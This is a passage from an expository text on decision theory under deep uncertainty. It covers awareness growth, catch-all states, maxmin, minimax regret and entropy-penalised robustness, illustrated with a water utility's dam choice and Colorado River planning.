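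Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, an error in the report could also mean the true risk is lower than stated. But when the stated risk is one in a billion, nearly any other value is higher, so allowing for error raises the estimate. The adjustment matters less for ordinary risks. If one argument in a thousand is flawed, a stated risk of 10% can rise to no more than about 10.1%. They also apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the reader should accept the reported one in a billion, and a 10% chance that the figure should be one in a million, the estimate is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure.

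### When a new possibility appears

The catch-all column is a placeholder. If the utility learns that the authority upstream might divert the river, that possibility moves out of the catch-all and into its own column. Coming to conceive of a possibility that was not on one's list is called *awareness growth*. Ordinary Bayesian learning uses evidence to rule out some of the listed possibilities, so it has no rule for adding a new one.

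The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed such a rule in 2013, under the name *reverse Bayesianism*. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) describes the new possibility as taking its probability from the old ones in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose the planner lists three possible main causes of future water shortages, with drought at 60%, silt filling the reservoir at 30% and leaks at 10%. She then thinks of diversion upstream and gives it 20%. The other three share the remaining 80% in their old proportions, so drought gets 48%, silt 24% and leaks 8%. If she later rules out diversion, ordinary Bayesian updating returns them to 60%, 30% and 10%, hence the rule's name.

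Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson gave a counterexample to reverse Bayesianism in their 2021 paper "Belief Revision for Growing Awareness". Your partner says she is working late, and then you see her go into your best friend's house. You can think of three explanations: they are having an affair, they are close friends, or they barely know each other. You think an affair is by far the most likely, with a probability of, say, 80%, compared with 16% for friendship. Then somebody points out that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. Reverse Bayesianism would keep an affair five times as likely as friendship. But friends who are planning a party have a reason to meet in secret, so friendship should now seem much more likely relative to an affair than it did before.

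A defender could treat "friends planning a party" as a separate explanation and keep the five-to-one ratio between an affair and friendship without a party. The rule's recommendation would then depend on how the planner words her list. Rewording also does not always help. Suppose the utility had given drought a 60% probability, largely because the river had run low for ten years. It then discovers that the authority upstream has been filling reservoirs, which would explain the low river. Drought should now become less likely relative to silt and leaks, as well as to diversion. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) notes a further difficulty when an opponent has chosen which new possibility to reveal.

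The general rule multiplies the modelled costs by 1 − q and leaves the proportions inside the model unchanged, which is reasonable while the planner does not know what is missing. Once she finds out, she can fill in part of the catch-all, but she may also have to revise G, the gain she expected from acting if the model is sound. Steele and Stefánsson accept in their book that awareness growth can change a person's beliefs in radical and unpredictable ways.

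### What is "none of the above" worth?

To choose between options, the planner also needs a cost for the catch-all. In *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014), Karni and Vierø extended their theory to people who expect to discover things they cannot yet describe. They add an outcome, "none of the above", to the list of known ones. With two options and two known outcomes, things can turn out in four ways. Adding the unknown outcome makes nine, because each option can now have any of three outcomes. The planner can then treat one option as more likely than another to have an unforeseen outcome.

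A person can bet on the unknown by promising to hand over whatever new thing turns up, if one does. But nobody can promise to hand over "something neither of us has thought of" if nothing new turns up, because there would be nothing to hand over. If somebody can rank bets that make sense, and her rankings meet the usual consistency conditions of expected-utility theory, those rankings determine a probability for a discovery and a single value for whatever she discovers. A low value reflects fear of the unknown, and a high one reflects excitement.

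Karni and Vierø illustrate this with two routes from Spain to India. On the familiar route round the Cape of Good Hope, a ship either arrives or sinks. Sailing west might end in some third way. Suppose arriving is worth 1 and sinking is worth 0, and the Cape route has an 80% chance of arriving, which makes it worth 0.8. If the western route has a 70% chance of arriving, a 10% chance of sinking and a 20% chance of something nobody has imagined, worth u, then it is worth 0.7 + 0.2u. A captain who prefers to sail west must therefore value the unknown outcome at more than 0.5.

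The theory also allows the chance of further surprises to change after each discovery. As explorers charted more of the Earth, fewer regions remained to be found, but the discovery of DNA's structure raised questions that nobody had been able to ask before. A planner who has just met her first surprise might therefore lower q or raise it, depending on whether the surprise seems to leave less or more to discover. Vierø's later paper extends the theory to plans over many periods, where the planner relies at each stage on her best estimate of how she will value future outcomes. When she discovers something new, she may change her plan while still thinking the original was right given what she was aware of at the time.

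A single value for the unknown may not capture how people feel about it. Walker and Dietz (2011) describe "ignorance aversion" in *A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness* as an aversion to uncertainty that comes from factors a person knows she is unaware of. A more serious limitation for a planner is that the theory infers u from choices already made. An observer can use it to find what value of u would make sense of the captain's decision to sail west, but it doesn't help a captain who is still undecided find u.

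Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, respond to the philosopher Laurie Paul, who argues that nobody can choose rationally whether to have a child, because only parents can know what parenthood is like. In their view, a person facing this choice has limited awareness. She can't list the relevant experiences, such as a kind of tiredness that still lets her function, but she can ask how somebody exactly like her, except more aware, would judge the outcome. She will usually be unsure of the answer, so she should average the judgements she thinks this person might make, weighting each by its probability.

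For the dam, the planner might imagine looking back in twenty years. She gives even odds that, in the cases her model missed, building cost 54 more than waiting or 24 less. The average, D, is then 15 and the threshold is 29%, the same as when the neighbour's reaction and the drought were equally likely. This time she only needs to predict how expensive each option will turn out to have been, without knowing about the neighbour or the drought.

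The simple average holds only if she is sure that her awareness will grow and that nothing else about her will change, expects her probabilities for the listed events and the catch-all to stay the same, and doesn't care which values she ends up with. Steele and Stefánsson have a more general principle for cases where the probabilities also change, and they accept that the simpler one may seldom apply. Their argument shows that an outcome she can't describe may still have an expected cost, but not where the even odds come from. The utility might get them from its file of past surprises, by working out for each one whether building or waiting would have been cheaper. A planner without such a file can average her imagined verdicts correctly but use odds she has made up.

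### Two proposals from 2026

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies a planner who acts on beliefs about what causes what, and then sees something that none of the planner's models allows. Its main example is a colonial governor of India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. Local people began breeding cobras to collect the money, some escaped, and the number in the city rose. In the theory, the governor has a second set of beliefs that replaces the first when the first proves impossible. The second set does not affect his decision to offer the bounty, because he does not expect to need it. The theory therefore describes how people recover from blind spots, but gives blind spots no weight in the original decision.

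Halpern and colleagues also show how a blind spot can last. They imagine a tribe whose members pray every morning to make the sun rise. The sun always rises, so they never see evidence against their belief. A planner's choices can keep her from discovering her errors in the same way. A utility that always waits will never find out how its neighbour would have reacted to a dam, and its file of surprises will contain nothing about that reaction.

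In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) let the catch-all affect the decision without requiring a full set of numbers. The planner gives each state of the world, including an unlabelled "residual state", a weight between 0 and 1 for how far it belongs on her list of possibilities. The weights need not add up to one, so she can raise one without lowering the others. She then states a lower and an upper limit for D instead of estimating it.

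In the dam example, let the modelled case have a weight of 1, and let D lie anywhere between −24 (the drought) and 54 (the neighbour). Building saves 6 in the modelled case, so it is still the better choice if 54 times the weight on the residual state is at most 6, which means a weight of up to 1/9. Above that, the rule does not determine the choice, because building would be better for some values of D within the limits and waiting would be better for others. No weight could make waiting the definite choice, since D might be negative. If the planner could establish that D was at least 30, a weight of 1/5 or more would be enough to favour waiting. This assumes that surprises are bad for the new project and harmless to the safe alternative, which is how Dominitz and Manski interpret the precautionary principle.

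The weights in this calculation function as probabilities, although Dominitz and Manski insist that they are not. A weight of 1/9 beside a weight of 1 gives the residual state a tenth of the total, which is the 10% break-even value of q from the first dam calculation. Dominitz and Manski also admit that a planner may find it hard to choose a weight for the residual state at all. Their proposal adds the pair of limits on D. Limits are easier to defend than a single figure, and the planner can see when they are too wide to settle the decision.

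### When the expected cost has no limit

Some harms may have no upper limit that a planner can state. In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman published what he called a "dismal theorem" about catastrophic climate change and how much people should give up today to have slightly more to live on in the future, in case it goes very badly. He assumed that consumption grows at an uncertain rate that follows a bell curve, and that people have to estimate the curve's width from a limited number of past observations. Averaging over all the widths that fit those observations gives a curve with fatter tails, so extreme losses are much more likely than on a bell curve of known width.

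Weitzman combined this with the standard assumption that an extra dollar matters more to people the poorer they are. In a common version, each halving of consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable, so after n halvings it is worth 4ⁿ times as much. With fat tails, the probability of n halvings shrinks only like 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Because 4ⁿ outgrows any fixed power of n, each further halving eventually adds more to the dollar's expected value than the last, and the total is infinite. Any finite number of observations leaves tails of this kind. Taken literally, the result implies that people should give up almost everything they have now for a little protection against the worst cases. Weitzman could make the answer finite by assuming a floor below which consumption cannot fall, but the answer then depends heavily on where he sets the floor.

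William Nordhaus, who built the best-known economic model of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only if the tails are fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. A simple case with losses counted in dollars shows why fat tails matter. Suppose the chance of losing more than x dollars falls in proportion to 1/x. Each tenfold range of losses, such as $1 million to $10 million or $10 million to $100 million, then adds the same amount to the expected loss, which is therefore infinite. If the chance falls in proportion to 1/x² instead, each range adds only a tenth as much as the one before, and the expected loss is finite. Records of past losses seldom extend far enough to show which curve is right.

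The condition on the value of a dollar is also hard to accept literally. Someone who met it would pay nearly all her income to remove any chance, however small, of being left with nothing. People who cross busy roads to save a minute do not behave as though total ruin were infinitely bad. Nordhaus still agreed with Weitzman that the choice of distribution can matter a great deal, and this part of the theorem holds up best. Two distributions may fit the same records equally well but give completely different expected costs.

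D is the difference between the two options' expected costs. If both options leave some chance of unlimited loss, both expected costs are infinite and D is undefined. An unlimited expected loss is therefore not automatically a reason for restraint. A planner would need to show that one option makes the catastrophe less likely or less severe.

### Which numbers can a planner defend?

A planner can usually defend an estimate of q more easily than one of D, because q is a share of cases and no single case can change it much. If 10 out of 50 similar plans failed because of an omission, one more failure would raise the estimate only from 20% to about 22%. D is an average cost, which one extreme case can change a lot. If acting cost 10 more than holding back in 14 past surprises and 1,000 more in a fifteenth, the fifteenth would raise the average from 10 to 76. Dam overruns are skewed in the same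 way, with a few extreme cases raising the average.

She can defend a figure for D if she has a long record of similar surprises with no enormous ones among them, and some reason to think that enormous ones cannot happen. A physical limit, a contract or an insurance policy may provide that reason by capping what a failure can cost. Without such a record, she can still calculate how large D would have to be to change her decision. By the general rule, holding back is cheaper only if D is more than G(1 − q)/q. For the dam, where G is 6, D has to be more than 24 if q is 20%. If q is 6%, the earlier estimate for surprises of a new kind, D has to be more than 94, provided that adding the known kinds to the model has not changed G.

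Suppose the utility can show that a failed dam would never cost it more than 90 above the cost of waiting. If q is 6%, it should then build, and it doesn't need to estimate D. If q is 20%, the same cap doesn't settle the question, and the planner has to narrow the range or use a different rule. The collider's physicists had no record of similar cases, and they couldn't cap the loss at anything less than everyone on Earth. They could still add independent arguments for safety, making it less likely that every argument was wrong.

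## Which decision rules work without trusted probabilities?

Suppose the water utility's planner now knows about both surprises and has added the neighbour's reaction and the unforeseen drought to her table as ordinary columns, but her advisers can't agree how likely either one is. If she assumed a 10% chance of failure, with the two surprises equally likely, building now would have the lowest expected cost, at 12.75 against 13.7 for building in stages and 16.65 for waiting. If she doesn't trust those probabilities, she can use a rule that ignores them or one that allows for errors in them.

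| Option | As modelled | Neighbour reacts | Drought | Worst cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | 70 | 5 | 70 | 54 |
| Build in stages | 13 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 14 |
| Wait | 16 | 16 | 29 | 29 | 24 |

### The worst cost and the largest regret

The simplest rule looks only at the highest cost of each option and chooses the option for which it is lowest. If c(a, s) is the cost of option a in state s, the planner looks for

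min over a of [max over s of c(a, s)].

Abraham Wald made this rule central to statistics in 1950. Economists who count benefits instead of costs call it maximin. In the dam example, the utility would wait, because waiting costs at most 29 in any of the listed states, while the other options could cost as much as 30 and 70. But if the utility's model is right, waiting costs 16 instead of 10.

A disaster that does the same damage whatever the utility decides can still change which option the rule selects. If the planner adds an earthquake that would raise the modelled cost of every option by 200, the worst costs become 210, 213 and 216, and the rule now selects building.

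*Regret* avoids this problem. It is the difference between the cost of the chosen option and the cost of whichever option would have been best in that state:

regret of a in s = c(a, s) − min over b of c(b, s).

The *minimax regret* rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. If the neighbour reacts, waiting costs least, at 16, so building now has a regret of 54 and building in stages a regret of 14. In a drought, building now costs least, at 5, so waiting has a regret of 24. The rule chooses the staged dam, whose largest regret is 14, although it is not the cheapest option in any column. The earthquake would add regrets of only 0, 3 and 6, so it would not change the choice.

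The economist Charles Manski recommends using regret to make decisions when the evidence fits several theories equally well. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) uses medical treatment as an example. Suppose 80% of patients received an old treatment and half of them recovered, while 20% received a new one and 90% of them recovered. Doctors may have given the new treatment to healthier patients, so the records don't show how either group would have done on the other treatment. If everyone had received the old treatment, the recovery rate would have been between 40%, if none of the patients who got the new one would have recovered on the old one, and 60%, if all of them would have. The same reasoning gives a range of 18% to 98% for the new treatment.

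The worst-case rule favours the old treatment, because 40% is better than 18%. Minimax regret favours the new one, because choosing it could lose at most 42 percentage points of recovery (60 − 18), while choosing the old one could lose up to 58 (98 − 40). If the health service can treat patients differently, the minimax-regret choice is to give the new treatment to 58% of them and the old one to the rest, which reduces the largest regret to about 24 points. The worst-case rule tends to favour the option with the longer record simply because its range is narrower.

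Manski and two colleagues applied minimax regret to climate policy in 2021. Several dozen groups run climate models, and nobody has found a reliable way to rank the models. Manski's team treated each credible model as possibly correct, instead of averaging the forecasts, and compared policies by how far each could fall short of the best policy for whichever model turned out to be correct. Planners also use regret in computer searches for robust plans.

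### Sets of probabilities

A planner often knows something about the probabilities, even if she can't defend exact figures. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for this situation, called *maxmin expected utility*. The planner keeps a set P of probability distributions that she considers possible and judges each option by its worst expected result over the set. For costs, she looks for

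min over a of [max over p in P of E_p c(a)],

where E_p c(a) is the expected cost of option a under the distribution p. If P contains a single distribution, this is the ordinary expected-cost rule. If it contains every possible distribution, it is the worst-cost rule.

The reason for using a set of probabilities comes from Ellsberg's urn, in which a third of the balls are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A bet on red wins a third of the time, but a bet on black might never win. A bet on "black or yellow" wins two-thirds of the time, but a bet on "red or yellow" might win only a third of the time. Maxmin therefore favours the first bet in each pair, as many people do. These preferences break Savage's *sure-thing principle*, which holds that if two options have the same result in some state, that state should not affect the choice between them. The two pairs differ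 only in what yellow pays, and within each pair yellow pays the same on both bets. Formenti argues that the preferences are still reasonable, at least when the stakes are high, because the bettor has evidence about red but none that would fix the probability of black.

People's actual choices are less cautious than maxmin implies. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided a budget among three securities, each of which paid out in one of three states. The subjects knew that one state had a probability of one third, but not how the remaining two thirds was split between the other two. They could avoid the ambiguity by buying equal amounts of the two ambiguous securities.

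Their choices fitted expected utility about as well as the choices of people in a second experiment who knew all three probabilities. Dembo and colleagues also fitted a model that weights the worse and the better of the two ambiguous payoffs. A weight of one half on the worse payoff gives ordinary expected utility, and a weight of one gives maxmin with every split allowed. The best-fitting weights clustered just above one half. This model described 43% of the subjects better, and a model with fixed, equal probabilities described 45% better. The experiment supports making some allowance for ambiguity, but gives little support to considering only the worst case.

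In the dam example, suppose the advisers agree that the chance of failure is at most u, but not on how to divide it between the neighbour and the drought. The worst distribution for each option puts all of u on whichever surprise costs that option more. The expected cost is then 10 + 60u for building now, 13 + 17u for building in stages and 16 + 13u for waiting. If u is 10%, these are 16, 14.7 and 17.3, so the utility should build in stages. Building now is best if u is below about 7%, and waiting is best only if u is above 75%. Advisers who put the limit anywhere between those values would all recommend building in stages.

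### A penalty for distance from the model

Formenti points out that maxmin treats all the distributions in a fixed set alike and ignores those outside it. A planner who sets u at 10% therefore takes a 10% chance of failure as seriously as any smaller chance, but ignores a 10.1% chance.

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent replaced the edge with a gradual penalty. Their planner starts from a single reference distribution m, her best model. She looks for the distribution p that makes an option look worst, but subtracts a penalty that grows as p moves away from m:

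max over p of [E_p c − λR(p‖m)].

R is the *relative entropy*, the sum over states of p log(p/m). It is zero when p and m are the same and grows as they diverge. The number λ sets the price of moving away from m, so a low λ means a strong fear that the model is wrong. The worst p multiplies the reference probability of each state by exp(c/λ) and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Putting that p back into the formula gives a single figure for each option:

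λ log E_m[exp(c/λ)].

With λ = 20 and the same reference probabilities as before (90% for the modelled case and 5% for each surprise), the worst p for building now raises the chance that the neighbour reacts from 5% to about 52%. The expected cost under this p is 40.9, and subtracting the penalty of 17.6 leaves about 23.3. The same calculation gives about 14.2 for the staged dam and about 16.9 for waiting, so the utility should build in stages. The worst p differs between options. For waiting, it raises the chance of drought from 5% to about 9%.

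Unlike the worst-cost rule, this rule needs a full set of starting probabilities, though it doesn't rely on them completely. The planner also has to choose λ. On these figures, waiting is best if λ is below about 4, the staged dam is best if it is between about 4 and 100, and building now is best if it is above about 100.

Hansen and Sargent suggest choosing λ so that the planner's data could not easily distinguish the feared distribution from her own. With λ = 20, the feared chance that neighbours react is about half. If the utility had records of 20 similar dams, it would surely have noticed a rate that high, so λ = 20 would be too pessimistic an assumption. With λ = 60, the feared chance is about 13%, which records of 20 dams could hardly rule out, and the staged dam is still the cheapest. Economists have applied the rule to many problems, including how central banks should set interest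 rates.

The form of the penalty matters too. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe an alternative that, for costs, adds the variance divided by 2λ to the expected cost. With λ = 20, it gives about 17.1 for building now, 14.1 for the staged dam and 16.9 for waiting. The staged dam still ranks first, but building now looks much less dangerous because the variance penalty gives less weight to its cost of 70 than the exponential penalty does.

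A planner may also trust some parts of her model more than others. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (Andrews, Li and Shang, 2026) combines the penalty with constraints that every alternative distribution must satisfy. Suppose the planner trusts her 10% chance of failure but not the even split between the surprises. The penalty rule, still with λ = 20, then gives about 14.7 for building now, 13.9 for the staged dam and 16.8 for waiting. Most of the extra cost of building under the original rule came from the possibility that failure was far more likely than 10%, which she has now ruled out.

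Andrews and colleagues apply their rule to researchers who estimate a quantity, such as the effect of a treatment, from a large sample. If harm grows with the square of the error and the researcher imposes no constraints, the standard maximum-likelihood estimate is still the best one, so a researcher who distrusts the model has no reason to change her estimate, just as the utility can ignore its blind spots when D is zero. They also find that discarding the distrusted parts of a model, a common practice in economics, makes sense only for someone with an extreme fear of misspecification.

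### Separating ambiguity from misspecification

Suppose the planner hires two consultants. Both put the chance of failure at 10%, but one attributes 8 percentage points to the neighbour and 2 to the drought, and the other does the reverse. She doesn't know which is right and suspects both are wrong. Applying maxmin to the two sets of figures deals with the first problem, ambiguity, but not the second, misspecification.

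The criterion of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues deals with both. They call the models that the planner can defend on scientific or other substantive grounds *structured models*. For costs, with M as the set of structured models, the criterion gives each option the value

max over p of [E_p c − min over m in M of d(p, m)].

Here d(p, m) measures the distance between the distributions p and m, and is zero only when they are the same. The planner considers every distribution p over her listed states, but penalises each one by its distance from the nearest structured model. The distributions outside M are not based on any theory, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call them a "protective belt" around the models she takes seriously.

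If d is infinite for every p outside M, the criterion reduces to maxmin over M. A maxmin planner therefore guards against ambiguity but is neutral towards misspecification. If d is λ times the relative entropy, the planner works out Hansen and Sargent's figure for each structured model and uses the highest. For the two consultants, this gives:

| Option | Ambiguity only (maxmin) | Ambiguity and misspecification (λ = 20) |
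|---|---|---|
| Build now | 14.7 | 28.5 |
| Build in stages | 14.3 | 15.0 |
| Wait | 17.0 | 17.4 |

Adding the penalty for fear of misspecification nearly doubles the figure for building now and hardly changes the other two. Without it, building now has the lower expected cost under one consultant's figures, at 10.8 against 13.1 for the staged dam, while the staged dam has the lower expected cost under the other's, at 14.3 against 14.7. With the penalty, the staged dam is better under both. In the theory, the planner can defend a preference to others when it holds under all her structured models, as this one does. When the models give different rankings, she still has to choose, and in the basic version of the theory she cautiously uses the worst figure. In the version published in 2025, she can also combine the figures differently, so she can fear that both consultants are wrong without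 assuming the worst about which of them is closer to the truth.

Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, separate how much ambiguity a planner perceives from how much she dislikes it. The planner assigns probabilities to models and updates those probabilities as data arrive. Her dislike of ambiguity determines how wide a set of distributions she guards against. The set shrinks as the data favour one model more strongly. A shrinking set offers no protection if none of the models is right, so Van Oosten and Wang treat misspecification separately, with an entropy penalty.

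Van Oosten and Wang also show that averaging the risk figures from different models, a common way of combining them, can hide risk. Banks measure risk by *expected shortfall*, the average loss in some worst fraction of cases. Suppose two equally credible models of a loan both put the chance of losing $100 at 50%. The expected loss in the worst half of cases is $100 under each, so the average of the two is also $100. If one model instead puts the chance at 100% and the other at 0%, the average falls to $50, even though the overall chance of a loss is still 50% and the models now disagree completely. Van Oosten and Wang avoid this problem by applying the measure to combined distributions and taking the worst result.

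### Which cases and which options are in the table?

Critics of worst-case rules object that the choice depends on which cases the planner includes. If the dam table had only the "as modelled" and "drought" columns, the worst-cost rule would favour building now. Adding a column for the neighbour's reaction changes the choice to waiting, however unlikely that reaction is. An adviser who wants a particular result could therefore get it by choosing which disasters to put in the table. Using a set of probabilities raises the same difficulty, because the maxmin rule does not determine which set the planner should use, as Van Oosten and Wang note.

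One reply is to let the data determine the set. Rosenthal (2025), in *Prior-Free Blackwell*, studies a planner who considers every distribution that fits her data and assumptions, and no others. This approach produced the ranges of 40% to 60% and 18% to 98% in the medical example, without anyone having to decide which cases were bad enough to include. Rosenthal also shows that if one source of data always rules out every distribution that another does, it is at least as useful for every decision of this kind.

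His planner observes the whole distribution of the data, as if she had an unlimited sample, and starts from a finite list of states. The reply is therefore strongest when there are many records of the outcome that matters. The utility's rainfall records contain no information about how an upstream authority reacts to dams, so that probability could still be anywhere between 0 and 100%. The planner would need other evidence or a judgement she could not base on data.

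The statistician Herman Chernoff raised a different objection to minimax regret in 1954. Under this rule, the choice between two options can depend on a third that nobody would choose. Suppose the utility could also sell its right to dam the river and buy water elsewhere. This would cost 40 as modelled, 60 in a drought, and only 4 if the upstream authority is the kind that would react to a dam, because the authority would then pay a lot for the right.

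The lowest cost in the neighbour column then falls from 16 to 4, which raises the regrets of the other options there by 12. The largest regrets become 66 for building now, 26 for the staged dam, 24 for waiting and 55 for selling. Under the regret rule, the utility should now wait, even though the costs of waiting and of the staged dam haven't changed and selling is a poor choice. The recommendations under the expected-cost and worst-cost rules would stay the same.

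It is reasonable for regret to depend on the available options if the list of options is complete. Manski describes regret as a measure of how much the planner's ignorance reduces the quality of her decision, and a new option changes what she could have achieved with full knowledge. But planners overlook options as well as outcomes, so a planner who uses minimax regret may choose the wrong one of two listed options because she has missed a third, even if the third isn't worth choosing. She can check for this by recalculating with each serious proposal added or removed. In the original dam table, the staged dam still has the lowest maximum regret if the utility rules out either building now or waiting.

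### States missing from the list

The planner could do all these calculations only because she had listed the neighbour and the drought. When she first compared the options, she had only the "as modelled" column. In that column, the worst costs are 10, 13 and 16, the regrets are 0, 3 and 6, and the single scenario must have a probability of 100%, so building now is the best option under every rule.

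The entropy penalty cannot correct this, however fearful the planner is. It multiplies the reference probability of each state by exp(c/λ), so a state with probability zero stays at zero. If she gives the neighbour's reaction a chance of one in a million and everything else to the modelled case, the penalty rule with λ = 2 puts the cost of building at about 42. A remote possibility can therefore dominate the decision if it is on the list. If she gives the neighbour's reaction no chance at all, the cost is 10 for any λ. In the terminology of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, relative entropy is a *divergence*, a kind of distance that becomes infinite when p assigns positive probability to something that has zero probability under the model.

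The general criterion also allows some distances that remain finite when p gives weight to a state that every structured model rules out. With such a distance, the planner can guard against events that she has listed but wrongly dismissed, though not against events that she hasn't listed.

Manski describes the state space as a list of "known unknowns" and says decision theory assumes that the decision maker does not consider whether anything is missing from it. He writes that the theory "does not attempt to grapple with" unconceived alternatives, which he calls a hugely difficult possibility. He also quotes John Stuart Mill, who thought there were probably many hypotheses that fit the known facts but that "our minds are unfitted to conceive". In their work on a residual state, Manski and Dominitz try to go beyond the listed states, but their approach needs bounds on the costs in the residual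 state.

Adding a catch-all column raises the same difficulty for these rules. To use the worst-cost rule, the planner needs the highest possible cost of each option in that column. If she can't put a limit on any of these costs, every option has an unlimited worst cost and the rule can't rank them. To use minimax regret, she needs limits on how much worse each option could be than the best alternative. Without probabilities, she therefore depends more on her estimates of extreme costs.

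She can reduce the problem by describing states by their effects instead of their causes. If she replaces the column "the neighbour diverts the river" with "the reservoir cannot fill", it also covers a landslide, a court order and causes nobody has thought of, provided they affect costs in roughly the same way. The staged dam limits the loss in all these cases because the utility has spent less by the time it discovers the problem. The table still doesn't cover surprises whose effects she has never considered, such as a use for the river that makes the valley more valuable without a dam.

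## How do planners under deep uncertainty make robust plans?

The utility's planner could compare her options by hand because her table had only three columns. With a computer model of the river, she could fill in thousands, each for a different combination of rainfall, demand and building costs. Planners often work this way under *deep uncertainty*, when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. They look for a *robust plan*, which does acceptably well in many different futures but may not be the best in any of them.

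### Starting with the plan instead of the forecast

Planners usually make a forecast and then choose the plan that would do best if the forecast came true. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call this "predict-then-act". They think it works well when forecasts are accurate and nobody disputes them. Otherwise, people may argue about the forecast and never discuss the plan, or trust the forecast and choose a plan that fails if the forecast is wrong.

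*Robust Decision Making* (RDM), which Lempert and others developed at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reverses the order. The people involved first agree on their goals, their options and what they are unsure about, and pick a candidate plan, often the one they already have. Analysts run that plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, changing the assumptions each time, and record when it misses its goals. They then look for what the failures have in common. The planners revise the plan accordingly, the analysts test the new version under the same sets of assumptions, and the group weighs its extra cost against the failures it prevents. They repeat this until they are ready to settle on a plan.

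The search for what the failures have in common is called *scenario discovery*. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, describe the resulting scenarios as sets of futures in which a proposed policy fails to meet its goals. Suppose the utility tests building now in 1,000 simulated futures, counts any cost above 20 as a failure, and finds that the plan fails in 200 of them. A search program produces the description "the neighbour diverts more than a sixth of the river", which fits 180 futures, and the plan fails in 160 of those. The description has a *coverage* of 80%, because it fits 160 of the 200 failures, and a *density* of 89%, because the plan fails in 160 of the 180 futures it fits. Adding a second condition usually raises the density and lowers the coverage. Lempert (2016) also wants the description to be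 easy to interpret, since planners can do little with one that has six conditions.

An American debate about insurance shows how much the order can matter. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial property against terrorism, and Congress passed a law promising federal help with very large losses. Congress renewed the law in 2007, although the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. Both agencies assumed that, after a large attack, Congress would pay nothing to owners without insurance. RAND's analysts let that payment vary from 0 to 100% of the losses, along with 16 other uncertain quantities. Lempert and colleagues report that the agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had assumed almost any payment above zero. The analysts didn't need to predict how much Congress would pay, because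 the law saved money over most of the range.

### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million people in the American Southwest. In 1922, seven states agreed to divide 15 million acre-feet of its water a year, and in a 1944 treaty the United States promised Mexico another 1.5 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) In 2010, the states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river with them, began studying whether the river could meet these commitments over the next 50 years. They used robust decision making (RDM) to find out where the existing arrangements would fail.

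The Bureau combined six projections of demand, two sets of operating rules and 1,959 possible sequences of river flow to produce 23,508 futures. Some flow sequences came from measurements, others from reconstructions of earlier climates or from climate models. For each future, the Bureau's model simulated the rivers and 12 reservoirs month by month from 2012 to 2060. Two goals received the most attention. The upper states had to send downstream an average of at least 7.5 million acre-feet of water a year over every ten-year period, and the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, had to stay above 1,000 feet.

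Scenario discovery showed that Lake Mead was in danger when the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and the period included an eight-year drought averaging less than 13 million. Both conditions appear in the historical record. In the warmer climates that the models projected, they could occur unless precipitation was at least 5% above normal. The upper states' goal was in danger mainly when flows declined in ways that appeared only in the climate projections, so planners who tested the system only against past flows would have missed this danger.

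State officials and others then put together four packages of measures, such as saving water on farms, reusing wastewater and desalination. Each year in the simulations, a manager checked the levels of two lakes and the flow over the last five years, and started the next measure on the list when these fell below set thresholds. If supplies were declining, the broadest package and another designed for reliability protected Lake Mead most often, at $5.5–7.5 billion a year. A package with more environmental measures cost $4.75–5.25 billion but protected the lake less well.

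In later work, Evan Bloom compared threshold plans like these with two fixed plans. Leaving the existing arrangements alone did worst in dry futures, and carrying out every measure from the start did worst in wet ones. The threshold plans were more balanced, but still spent too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest. One reason is that planners are slow to recognise a bad future. In one of Bloom's simulations, a planner initially believes there is a 25% chance of a severe decline in the river, and the long-term flow then falls to about 12 million acre-feet a year. By 2040 she knows that supplies are declining, but still isn't sure that the decline is severe.

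The states went ahead with the measures they were least likely to regret. The analysis also showed that their list of options was too short. If a severe decline was about 30% likely, probably none of the packages would be enough, and the basin would need more drastic changes, such as new ways of pricing and trading water. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) describes the severity and length of the basin's drought as unexpected, even though the planners had tested their plans against thousands of possible futures.

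### Plans with signals fixed in advance

An *adaptive plan* sets out what to do first, what to monitor, and which readings should trigger a change. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency in southern California had a fixed 25-year water plan that ignored climate change. Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND tested it in 200 futures and counted it as a failure if it cost at least 20% more than the agency expected. It failed in about 120 of them. The main cause was a combination of lower rainfall, less water seeping into the ground and a larger effect of climate change on imported water. The plan performed reasonably well unless all three occurred together.

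RAND then tested the same first steps, but with the agency checking every five years whether supply was keeping up with demand and taking corrective action if the gap grew too large. Failures fell to about 30. The agency chose an adaptive plan that also began by expanding recycling and the storage of water from wet years, which cut failures to 25. Agreeing to check and respond therefore produced most of the improvement.

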